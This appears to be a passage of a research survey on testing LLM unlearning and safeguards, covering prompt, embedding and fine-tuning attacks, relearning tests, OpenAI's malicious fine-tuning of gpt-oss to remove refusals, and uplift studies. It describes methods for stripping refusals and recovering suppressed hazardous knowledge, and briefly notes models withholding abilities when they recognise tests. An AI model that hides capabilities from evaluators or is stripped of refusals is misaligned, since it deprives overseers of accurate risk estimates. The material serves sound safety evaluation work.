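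*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to replicating the study by Che's team. It applied twelve unlearning methods to the same Llama model and attacked the results with gradient-guided prompts, with 100 steps of fine-tuning on the material the model was meant to forget, and with 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. ELM again had almost no resistance to prompts. But resistance to prompts was more closely related to resistance to fine-tuning on the forgotten material than to unrelated fine-tuning, whereas Che's team had found its clearest correlations with unrelated fine-tuning.

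The experiments differ enough that both findings could be right. Fan's team used one model per method, while Che's used eight checkpoints. Fan's team also used 8,000 examples for unrelated fine-tuning, compared with 400 for Che's. Twelve models are also too few to settle the question. For now, an evaluator who wants to predict prompt attacks has no firm reason to prefer one kind of fine-tuning to the other.

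Fan and colleagues also tested two unlearning methods on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, but did not try prompt attacks on it. After fine-tuning on the forgotten material, the RMU model scored 79 percent and the NPO model, which was trained with a penalty on the original model's answers, scored 69. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, RMU scored 32 to 36 percent and NPO 53 to 70. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders under the two tampering attacks, so at least one of those orders must differ from their order under prompt attacks.

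Their other tests add a reason to distrust multiple-choice scores. On one question, two unlearned models chose the wrong letter, as intended. When asked for a written answer instead, one repeated a meaningless string and the other produced a nonsensical sentence. A low score after a prompt attack may therefore mean either that the model resisted the attack or that it has lost the ability to answer.

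### Ranking models without a bound

An attack that finds very little harm can still be good at ranking models. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, ran six kinds of prompt attack against 33 small open models. They tried 727 versions of each of 300 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any version worked. They then checked how well three tests that need little compute predicted the results: attacking the embeddings, starting the model's answer with a few agreeable words, and making the harmful request with no attack.

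Plain requests succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on most models, so their success rate was far from a bound on that of the full set of attacks. Across model families, however, the two success rates had a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two tests had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 with the full set. They often elicited far more harm than plain requests did, and their scores were more linearly related to the full set's, so they were more useful for predicting how high a model's score would be than for ranking models.

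Evaluators who use plain requests need a large sample, especially when models are hard to break. If a model complies with 1 harmful request in 200, an evaluator who tries 50 has a 78 percent chance of seeing no failures. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 22 percent. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks ranked models better than plain requests did when there were fewer than 50 requests. Embedding attacks took about 5 seconds per request on one processor, compared with a second for plain requests and roughly 29 minutes for the full set of prompt attacks.

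These results are about refusal, whereas Che's main experiment was about suppressed knowledge. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and if it occasionally answers a plain request it should refuse, that may indicate how fragile its refusals are. A model trained to unlearn a subject may answer every plain question wrongly whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. In Che's table, ELM had the lowest score before any attack but one of the highest after prompt attacks.

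### When every model fails

More recent work on larger models has focused on tampering itself. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. The most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74.

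The models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without an added defence all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, including two versions of Mistral 7B that had scored 0.31 and 0.64 before any tampering. Defences made little difference. A defence called CRL lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.88 to 0.87. Another, TAR, lowered it by 0.12, but the TAR model scored 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

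In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues found that bigger models were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones. With one kind of fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and its 8B version 0.83, while Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and its 8B version 0.81. With another kind, Qwen3 32B reached 0.88 and the 8B version 0.89. The tampering bound evidently stays high as models grow to this size. The benchmark has no prompt attacks, so the gap between that bound and what prompts can do might be larger or smaller than in Che's experiment.

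Embedding attacks can also succeed too often to tell defences apart. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a 2026 paper on a new defence, reports that unrestricted embedding attacks nearly always succeeded against every defence it tested. It therefore weakened the attacker to compare them. In one setting, the attacker could change only 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each token's embedding in Gemma 2 9B. This restriction makes the comparison informative again, but replacing one word with another generally changes far more than 112 numbers, so the attacker no longer covers prompt attacks and the results no longer bound them.

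## When an attack recovers unlearned knowledge, was the knowledge still in the model?

When an embedding attack makes a model output a fact it was meant to have forgotten, the unlearning may have left the fact in the weights, or the attack may have supplied it, which is called information injection. The attack success rate can be the same in both cases, so evaluators need other evidence to tell them apart.

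The Harry Potter test by Schwinn and colleagues is an example of such evidence. It had 55 short-answer questions. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5 percent correctly, and the unlearned version answered 3.6 percent. The team then optimised a vector to make the unlearned model begin its replies by agreeing to answer, and checked that these openings did not give away the answers. A single vector optimised on all 55 questions recovered 30.9 percent of the answers.

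The team also optimised a vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the remaining 42. It recovered the answers to 12 of them (28.6 percent). The vector can't have contained those answers, because the optimisation didn't use those questions, so they must have come from knowledge still in the model or from guessing.

Adding more vectors lowered the held-out result, from 28.6 percent with one vector to 16.7 percent with twenty. This also counts against injection, because if the vectors had been carrying answers, more vectors would have meant more room and probably more correct replies. Attacks tailored to one question also did worse than a single attack used for all questions, recovering at most 25.5 percent.

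Guessing is harder to rule out. The original model had one try at each question, whereas the attack succeeded if the right keyword appeared at any of 100 optimisation steps, including in text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. When the team sampled 100 replies to each question from the unlearned model, without any attack, they found 27.8 percent of the answers. Sampling adds no information to the model, so this too suggests that knowledge remained, but some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Testing a model not trained on the books, with the same number of tries, would show how many. The held-out figure is also unstable. When the team optimised the vector on half of the questions, it recovered answers to at most 5 of the 28 questions in the other half (17.9 percent).

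### An attack that can produce any text

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of attack differently. For each question, they optimised a separate set of vectors, called soft tokens, until the model produced a specific answer they already had. They then counted how many soft tokens this took, reasoning that the answers should be harder to extract if unlearning had worked.

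Their main set of facts was TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Llama 2 is older than TOFU, so its original training can't have included these facts. The attack needed 3.07 soft tokens on average for the model that had never been trained on the facts, 2.95 for one that had, and 3.06 to 3.40 after unlearning with seven methods. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the team allowed more optimisation steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

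A nonsignificant difference doesn't usually show that two things are equal, especially when the counts vary this much (the standard deviations were above 3). But a useful audit should at least separate a model that has just learned the facts from one that has never encountered them, and this audit found a difference of only 0.12 soft tokens between the two.

The team also used the attack to make a model output random strings. One soft token could force 150 random characters, and ten could force more than 400. There were 94 possible characters, so a string of 150 contains

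150 × log<sub>2</sub> 94 ≈ 983 bits

of information. The string was almost certainly not in the training data, so the soft token must have supplied all of it. Other work confirms that vectors have the room. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports compressing 7,168 tokens of text into 16 input vectors for a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, or 448 tokens per vector.

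Chen and colleagues conclude that soft-token attacks are unsuitable for auditing unlearning, but their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that optimising an attack towards a known answer can't show whether the model knew it. Schwinn's team did not give their attack the answers, and tested it on questions it had not been optimised on. Chen's team also found other evidence that the Harry Potter knowledge was still in the model. When they used the unlearned model in a chat format, it revealed all the supposedly forgotten information in response to prompts they had paraphrased by hand, and a company's customers could have entered similar prompts through a text box.

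### How many bits fit in a prefix?

Typed text holds much less information than a vector, but Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that it may still hold enough to supply the missing knowledge. They examined an attack by Łucki and colleagues (2024), who optimised a 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions. With this prefix in front of each question, an unlearned model scored nearly 55 percent on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test.

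The test has just under 1,300 questions. Choosing one of four options takes log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, so the correct answers would take up about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. Each token can therefore carry log<sub>2</sub> 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, and the prefix can carry about

100 × 15 = 1,500 bits.

By this count, the prefix has just enough room for the answers. It would need less, because the model can guess. If the prefix held the answers to 40 percent of the questions and the model guessed the rest, the model would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55 percent. Storing those answers takes only 1,300 × 0.40 × 2 = 1,040 bits.

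A prefix can have enough capacity to hold the answers without containing them. A 100-token recipe, for example, has the same capacity but contains no virology. A prefix can inject the answers only if the optimisation had access to them and the model can retrieve the right two bits for each question from a string it was never trained to decode. The random-string results don't show that a model can do this, because each of those soft tokens only had to produce one fixed output.

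### Where could the answers have come from?

We can better test the injection argument by tracing where an attack could have obtained the answers. Łucki's team optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits of information. That could be enough to teach the model a habit, such as preferring the longest option, but it is far too little to teach hundreds of separate facts.

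The recovered knowledge could also have come from the original model. The attack partly rewarded prefixes for making the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's, so some of the original's knowledge could have influenced the choice of tokens. But the attack compared the two models only on the few training questions, so the answers to all the others probably didn't come from the original. Evaluators could check by rerunning the attack without the comparison. This possibility hardly matters outside the laboratory, since an attacker who has the original model doesn't need the unlearned one.

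Feng's team trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP-Bio test itself until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. Putting this prefix before the test questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, or about 177 more correct answers. They regard this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge.

The prefix may instead have brought out biology knowledge or test-taking skills that the ordinary model already had, since that model had not undergone any unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three much larger models only the answer options, the models still scored between 50 and 55 percent. A score of 53.8 percent therefore doesn't require new facts, although a model as small as Llama 3.2 1B might not be able to use the same clues. Researchers could test this by optimising a second prefix on the ordinary model with the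 same seven questions. If the second prefix worked as well as the first, the overfitted copy had contributed nothing.

Feng's team also found that the results of these attacks depend heavily on how the model has to answer. With an optimised prefix, a model scored 53.9 percent when it had to choose a letter but only 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer. If the prefix had restored or supplied the facts, more of them would probably have appeared in the written answers. The prefix may have mostly made the model better at picking a letter.

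Fine-tuning can supply more information than a prefix, but we can still trace where the recovered knowledge came from. Feng and colleagues cite another result from Łucki's team, who fine-tuned an unlearned model on five samples of text that it was supposed to retain. Its score on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Five samples of harmless text can't contain the answers to the more than 400 additional questions about dangerous biology that the model got right. The final score is also well above what the larger models achieved from the answer options alone, so most of this knowledge must still have been in the weights.

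Results from larger amounts of fine-tuning are more ambiguous. Feng's team trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions improved significantly, although it had never seen those facts. The team attributes this to spurious correlations in the data. For example, an invented name might hint at a birthplace, or the correct options might share a style. The question set also has ten questions about each of 200 authors, so a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. Whatever the cause, a relearning test on this data can show an improvement when there is no forgotten knowledge to recover.

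### Facts that don't help with other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test to avoid this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. In symbols,

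I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test approximates it. The developer makes the model unlearn a set of facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. An attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tests it on the rest (157 questions). If the model can now answer the held-out questions, the fine-tuning must have undone whatever was hiding the answers, since the attacker didn't supply them.

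Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This ratio is slightly flattering to the attack because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent, for instance, 88 percent of that would be 70.4. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing gives

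(70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25) ≈ 83 percent.

Most of the knowledge had still come back.

As a control, they used random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2 percent on the held-out people after fine-tuning on the others. This is close to guessing, and the best of several runs should benefit from some luck. They ran this control only for the birth years. For the historical dates and the hazardous knowledge, they only chose unrelated questions and removed near-duplicates, so fine-tuning might have taught the model a little about the held-out facts.

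Unlearning also gave a different result for the birth years, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. Much of the knowledge came back after one unlearning method, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent after the other two. If the original model scored nearly 100 percent, a model with no knowledge of the birth years would have a recovery rate of about 31 percent, so these two methods may have removed almost everything. Developers who test unlearning on facts they recently taught a model may overestimate how well it works on older knowledge.

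An earlier version of the paper reported that these birth years could be recovered too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the information could no longer be recovered, which reversed the earlier conclusion.

Deeb and Roger checked that the test would find hidden knowledge by building a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The model then scored 35 percent on the birth years it was supposed to forget and 82 percent on others. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birth years quickly raised its score on the rest to 83 percent. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test might still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each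 fact in a different part of the model. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

Holding out a whole subject from the fine-tuning data gives even stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning unlearned models on hazardous biology also restored their knowledge of hacking, and vice versa. Biology texts can't have taught the models about hacking. Unlike in Łucki's result with five samples, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back. How easily knowledge returns therefore evidently depends on the unlearning method and the text.

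Relearning still works on many unlearned models. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of relearning raised average accuracy across biology and cybersecurity by 27 percentage points for a Llama 3.1 8B model unlearned with RMU, and by 30 points for a variant. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that recovered little. After 200 steps of relearning two of five forgotten topics, it correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 correctly. This slow rise would be expected if the training was teaching the model something new, though a small remainder of the old knowledge could also cause it.

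The size of the rise in accuracy can be misleading when models start from different scores. If one model goes from 25 to 45 percent and another from 40 to 50, the first gains twice as much, but the second ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses Deeb and Roger's test, therefore measures recovered knowledge by the final accuracy on held-out facts.

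### Models that were never taught

For hazardous biology, the best comparison for an unlearned model is one that never learned the material. O'Brien's team built several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, by removing documents on hazardous biology from the data before training. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the data. The models still saw a little of the material, since the list caught about 98 percent of the relevant documents in a check.

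These models' results show that 25 percent is the wrong baseline for WMDP-Bio. Three larger models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone, and the table separates these from the other 868.

| Training data | All questions (%) | Questions with clues in the options (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
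| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Models that had seen almost nothing about the subject still scored about 40 percent, probably thanks to general knowledge and test-taking skills.

In the most telling experiment, O'Brien's team fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. Models that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed by circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) quickly recovered it. The same articles did not change the filtered models' scores, so the articles can't have supplied the knowledge that the other models recovered.

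The filtered models were much harder to teach, and still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. In some of the models Che's team tested, a single step on harmless biology texts had restored most of the suppressed knowledge. The two teams used different models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the suppressed knowledge was still in the weights.

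Filtered models can also show when an attack only appears to recover knowledge. Attacks on their activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even though the models had little knowledge to recover. The same attacks failed when O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. They suspect that the attacks had found general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They were also surprised that adding deliberately false biology documents to the filtered models' training data often raised the models' scores, since the documents should not have taught them any correct facts.

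Few developers can afford to train a large model twice for a comparison like this. O'Brien's team spent $476,000 on computing for its training runs. Researchers can make the comparison more cheaply with invented facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) added made-up facts to some models and compared 820 attempts at unlearning with matching models retrained without those facts. Leftover knowledge could raise an unlearned model's score for matching the retrained one on questions used in training, so the study relied mainly on paraphrases that no training had used.

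### Counting what the attack adds

When no never-taught model exists, evaluators can compare the length of a prompt with the length of the text it produces. The adversarial compression ratio of a text y is

|y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output y exactly, and the bars stand for length in tokens. If a 6-token prompt produces a particular 24-token sentence, the ratio is 4. Six tokens can't spell out the sentence, so the model must have supplied much of it. According to Feng and colleagues, the researchers who proposed the ratio found that it was unchanged for Harry Potter text after the attempt to unlearn the books. This agrees with the held-out test by Schwinn's team.

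The ratio needs a baseline, because a model can complete many predictable sentences it has never seen. It works only for typed prompts. A soft token can carry hundreds of tokens of text, so it could give a ratio in the hundreds for a passage the model had never encountered. The ratio is also of little use for multiple-choice answers, which are only one letter long. When Feng's team adapted the method to WMDP questions, the results depended on the answer format. Both unlearning methods they tested made the correct letter slightly harder to elicit. When the model had to write out the answer, one method made it harder to elicit than before unlearning and the other made it easier. Feng and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as strong evidence that the information is present but a low one as inconclusive.

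*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. Encoding an example using a model's predictions takes many bits if the example is surprising and few if it is predictable. The measure adds up the bits needed for each example just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same examples. The difference estimates how much information has moved from the data into the weights.

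Suppose a model absorbs 150 bits while relearning some facts, then correctly answers 400 held-out questions with four options each. If the answers are independent and the model isn't guessing, they amount to 800 bits, so at least 650 bits must have been in the model already. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators decide in advance how much information each attack may add, an "injection budget". They admit that the existing ways of measuring this are rough.

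### When injection does not matter

How much it matters that an attack can inject information depends on why someone is testing the model. If a person has asked a company to delete their data, the company needs to know whether the data are still in the weights. An auditor can't find this out by optimising a soft token towards the person's address until the model outputs it.

The publisher of an open-weight model that could help someone build a biological weapon cares whether attackers can cheaply teach the model what the developer removed, because that would be dangerous even if the unlearning worked. A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop them, since each of O'Brien's longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. The team expects getting good training material to be the main obstacle. It notes that the WMDP tests and the accompanying collections of text cost more than $200,000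 to produce, though an attacker might manage with less.

Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien's filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Any user of a chatbot can paste in such a summary, so for a closed service this is a more realistic form of injection than a soft token. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, but every defence failed when the team combined the summaries with fine-tuning. By contrast, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that adding examples of other questions and answers to the prompt generally left unlearned models near chance or made them worse.

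Such a result counts as harm from the model only to the extent that the attacker could not have achieved it without the model. An attacker who must already have the exact answer to optimise a soft token gains nothing when the model outputs that answer. But someone with papers they can't understand might gain a lot from a model that can explain and combine them. The test with summaries doesn't measure this kind of help, because O'Brien's team asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary.

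## What does a worst-case capability test show about real misuse?

O'Brien's summaries tested whether a model could use a fact that its prompt already contained. Someone planning an attack would want help with harder tasks, such as designing an experiment, finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a computer network. Developers test these skills before release, usually by counting how many tasks the model completes.

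A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out (elicit it), so it is evidence of inability only if the elicitation was strong. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model released in August 2025 that anyone can download, scored zero on a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer them. Experts scored about 20 percent. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy did better than the experts.

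A "helpful-only" model complies with every request. The helpful-only version of an open-weight model shows what someone who downloads it could have after a little fine-tuning. For a closed service, the helpful-only version shows roughly what a user could get by bypassing every safeguard, so evaluators can estimate the worst case without searching for jailbreaks. If the safeguards are good, that estimate will be well above what users can actually get.

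Evaluators still test models with safeguards removed. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model, including one with no biological safeguards. Another early version had only its external filters switched off, and it rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI replaced that version after learning of the problem, and the new one refused every such request. Testing only the complete product would not have revealed the problem, because the external filters were blocking the same requests.

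Removing a model's refusals shows only what it can already do. An attacker with the weights can also connect the model to a web browser and train it on material collected by experts, so a worst-case test of an open-weight model has to include both.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace's team at OpenAI imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one a good deal further. The team played the attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, which outsiders don't have. They called the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

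The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. An attacker needs both results, so Zloczower and colleagues count a fine-tuning attack as successful only if the model complies and stays capable.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and collected public and internal sets of biology questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. So the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

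The cybersecurity test used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weakened program to find hidden text. The model had a terminal, standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

The biology scores rose substantially. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how questions and lower on the other three tests. It remained below the expert baseline for debugging protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that task. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3.

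Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and using the browser. A much poorer attacker could probably do both, so the attack may be more realistic than its million-dollar budget suggests.

gpt-oss hardly improved at cybersecurity. It had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it didn't try to use the browser in 74 percent of cases. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Training it on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps added no more than four percentage points.

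The team also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0 percent. Five networks are too few to show that the models would rarely succeed. A model that could break into 45 percent of networks like these would still fail on all five about one time in twenty (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05).

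Repeated attempts could raise the score on the professional challenges. To estimate how many the model would need, the team fitted the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>, where m = k<sup>α</sup>.

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt helps less. The fitted curve reached 75 percent after 367 attempts.

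Such extrapolations are sensitive to α. If p were 5 percent, for example, independent attempts would reach 75 percent after about 27 tries, but with α at 0.5 it would take about 27<sup>2</sup> = 729. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for weaknesses on its own computers, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

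### Was the attack strong enough?

The team gives several reasons it may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Its training sets were small and had gaps. For example, they included many cryptography puzzles but no real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. The tools were also basic, although other researchers had improved results by having one AI agent plan the work and assign parts of it to other agents.

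An attacker could also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The company had removed hazardous material, roughly halving several biology datasets. The team doubted that restoring it would help much, because gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data had not been cut this way. But this compares only two models, which also differ in other ways, and a model can still learn a lot of biology from half of a large dataset. O'Brien's much stricter filter did lower biology scores. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that differences in how the data was filtered may explain why filtering worked in one case and not the other.

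A worst-case estimate can also be too low because attackers may combine several models, using each for something the others can't or won't do. A model may also withhold an ability when it recognises a test. This is a growing concern because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

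Evaluators can check their elicitation on a model whose real ability they know. One way is to train a "password-locked" model, which does well only if the prompt contains a secret password and otherwise imitates a weaker model. Testers who don't know the password then try to bring out the hidden ability. Suppose the locked model scores 30 percent without the password and 70 percent with it. If the testers reach 68 percent, they have recovered

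(68 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 95 percent

of what was hidden. If they reach 40 percent, they have recovered only a quarter, and nobody should take a low score from the same methods as evidence of inability.

This check has the same limit as planting a weakness to see whether a search finds it, since something hidden on purpose may be unusually easy to find. It also covers only abilities the model already has. Malicious fine-tuning is meant to add new ones as well, and unlocking a password-protected ability doesn't measure how much a model could still learn. The gpt-oss study included no such check, so its claim to strong elicitation rests on the methods it used and on the finding that several alternatives added little.

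Outsiders reviewed the methods before release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, seven of them about drawing out more of the model's capabilities. For example, it asked for training data closer to the protocol test, and OpenAI responded with the protocols containing planted errors. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight in its table and described one more as partly addressed.

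In the review, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. The review left out, for example, a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the retrained model for others to build on.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the harm people could do with it. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what they could already do with other tools. If five equally dangerous models are already available for download, a sixth may have a high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

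OpenAI's case on absolute risk had two steps. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. Readers can check the first step against published scores, but the second is harder to check. METR notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on protocol errors. o3 also fell short on a newer troubleshooting test. When METR asked for clear criteria for "High", OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally but did not share them. By then it was treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 can't have been very far below that level.

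For marginal risk, the team compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It did not give these models the same malicious fine-tuning. The comparison therefore tends to overstate what gpt-oss added, as a little algebra shows. The worst harm possible with a model is the harm found plus the search gap, so

true difference = measured difference + gap for gpt-oss − gap for the other model.

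Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 percent on a test and could reach 52 with perfect elicitation. Another model scores 45 percent without fine-tuning and could reach 51 with perfect elicitation. The measured difference is 5 points, but the true difference is 52 − 51 = 1 point.

In the tests with SecureBio, gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Some or all of that lead may be due to the extra training. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for those tests, and their absence can also make gpt-oss look like a bigger step. The team then compared the released version without browsing to the other models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well, and the team concluded that the marginal risk was small. The real lead was probably smaller than the measured one, which supports that conclusion.

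OpenAI's o3 does not belong in this comparison in the same way, because the biology tests used a helpful-only version that ordinary users never had. Those users reached o3 through a service whose operator could watch for misuse and cut them off, whereas nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. Evaluators who treated the helpful-only o3 as something attackers already had would understate what gpt-oss added.

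Small marginal risks can also be misleading because they add up over time. If ten developers each release a model that is two points better than the last, every release looks minor, but together they add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

### Open-weight models since then

The gpt-oss scores are now out of date. Casper's team cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. They still trail by some months. If the gap is no more than a year, open-weight models in December 2026 can do roughly what the leading closed models could do at the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone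 who downloads a model of similar ability can run it without external filters and train it not to refuse.

This is an inference from a general lag, and a particular open-weight model may be better or worse at biology than its overall ability suggests. A direct test would be more convincing, but no developer appears to have published a study like OpenAI's for a leading open-weight language model of late 2026.

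The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. Removing hazardous data before training reduced the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, though some difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones. In 2025, OpenAI could cite tests on which its fine-tuned model fell short of experts. When a model passes nearly every written test, evaluators have to find out how much written answers matter in practice.

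### What novices do with the answers

Few real attackers have OpenAI's training methods, so the gpt-oss test may overstate how well they could get a model to answer questions. But the biology tests consisted of written questions, so even a perfect score would not show that an attacker could obtain materials, do the physical work and avoid being caught. The test could also understate the risk, because a model with a mediocre score might still be useful to someone who consults it every day for months and tells it what went wrong.

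Studies of "uplift" measure what a model adds to a person's own abilities. In a typical study, one group has AI and the internet and another has only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with technical training each worked either with AI or without it. The AI group had several leading models from 2025 and, for the longest tasks, up to 13 hours.

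Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.63 to 6.87 because the number of people was small. Novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

The models often did even better alone than the people using them. A study whose participants use AI poorly therefore underestimates what the model makes possible. Because an attacker could copy a model's answer, evaluators should use the higher of the model's score and the assisted person's score for written tasks.

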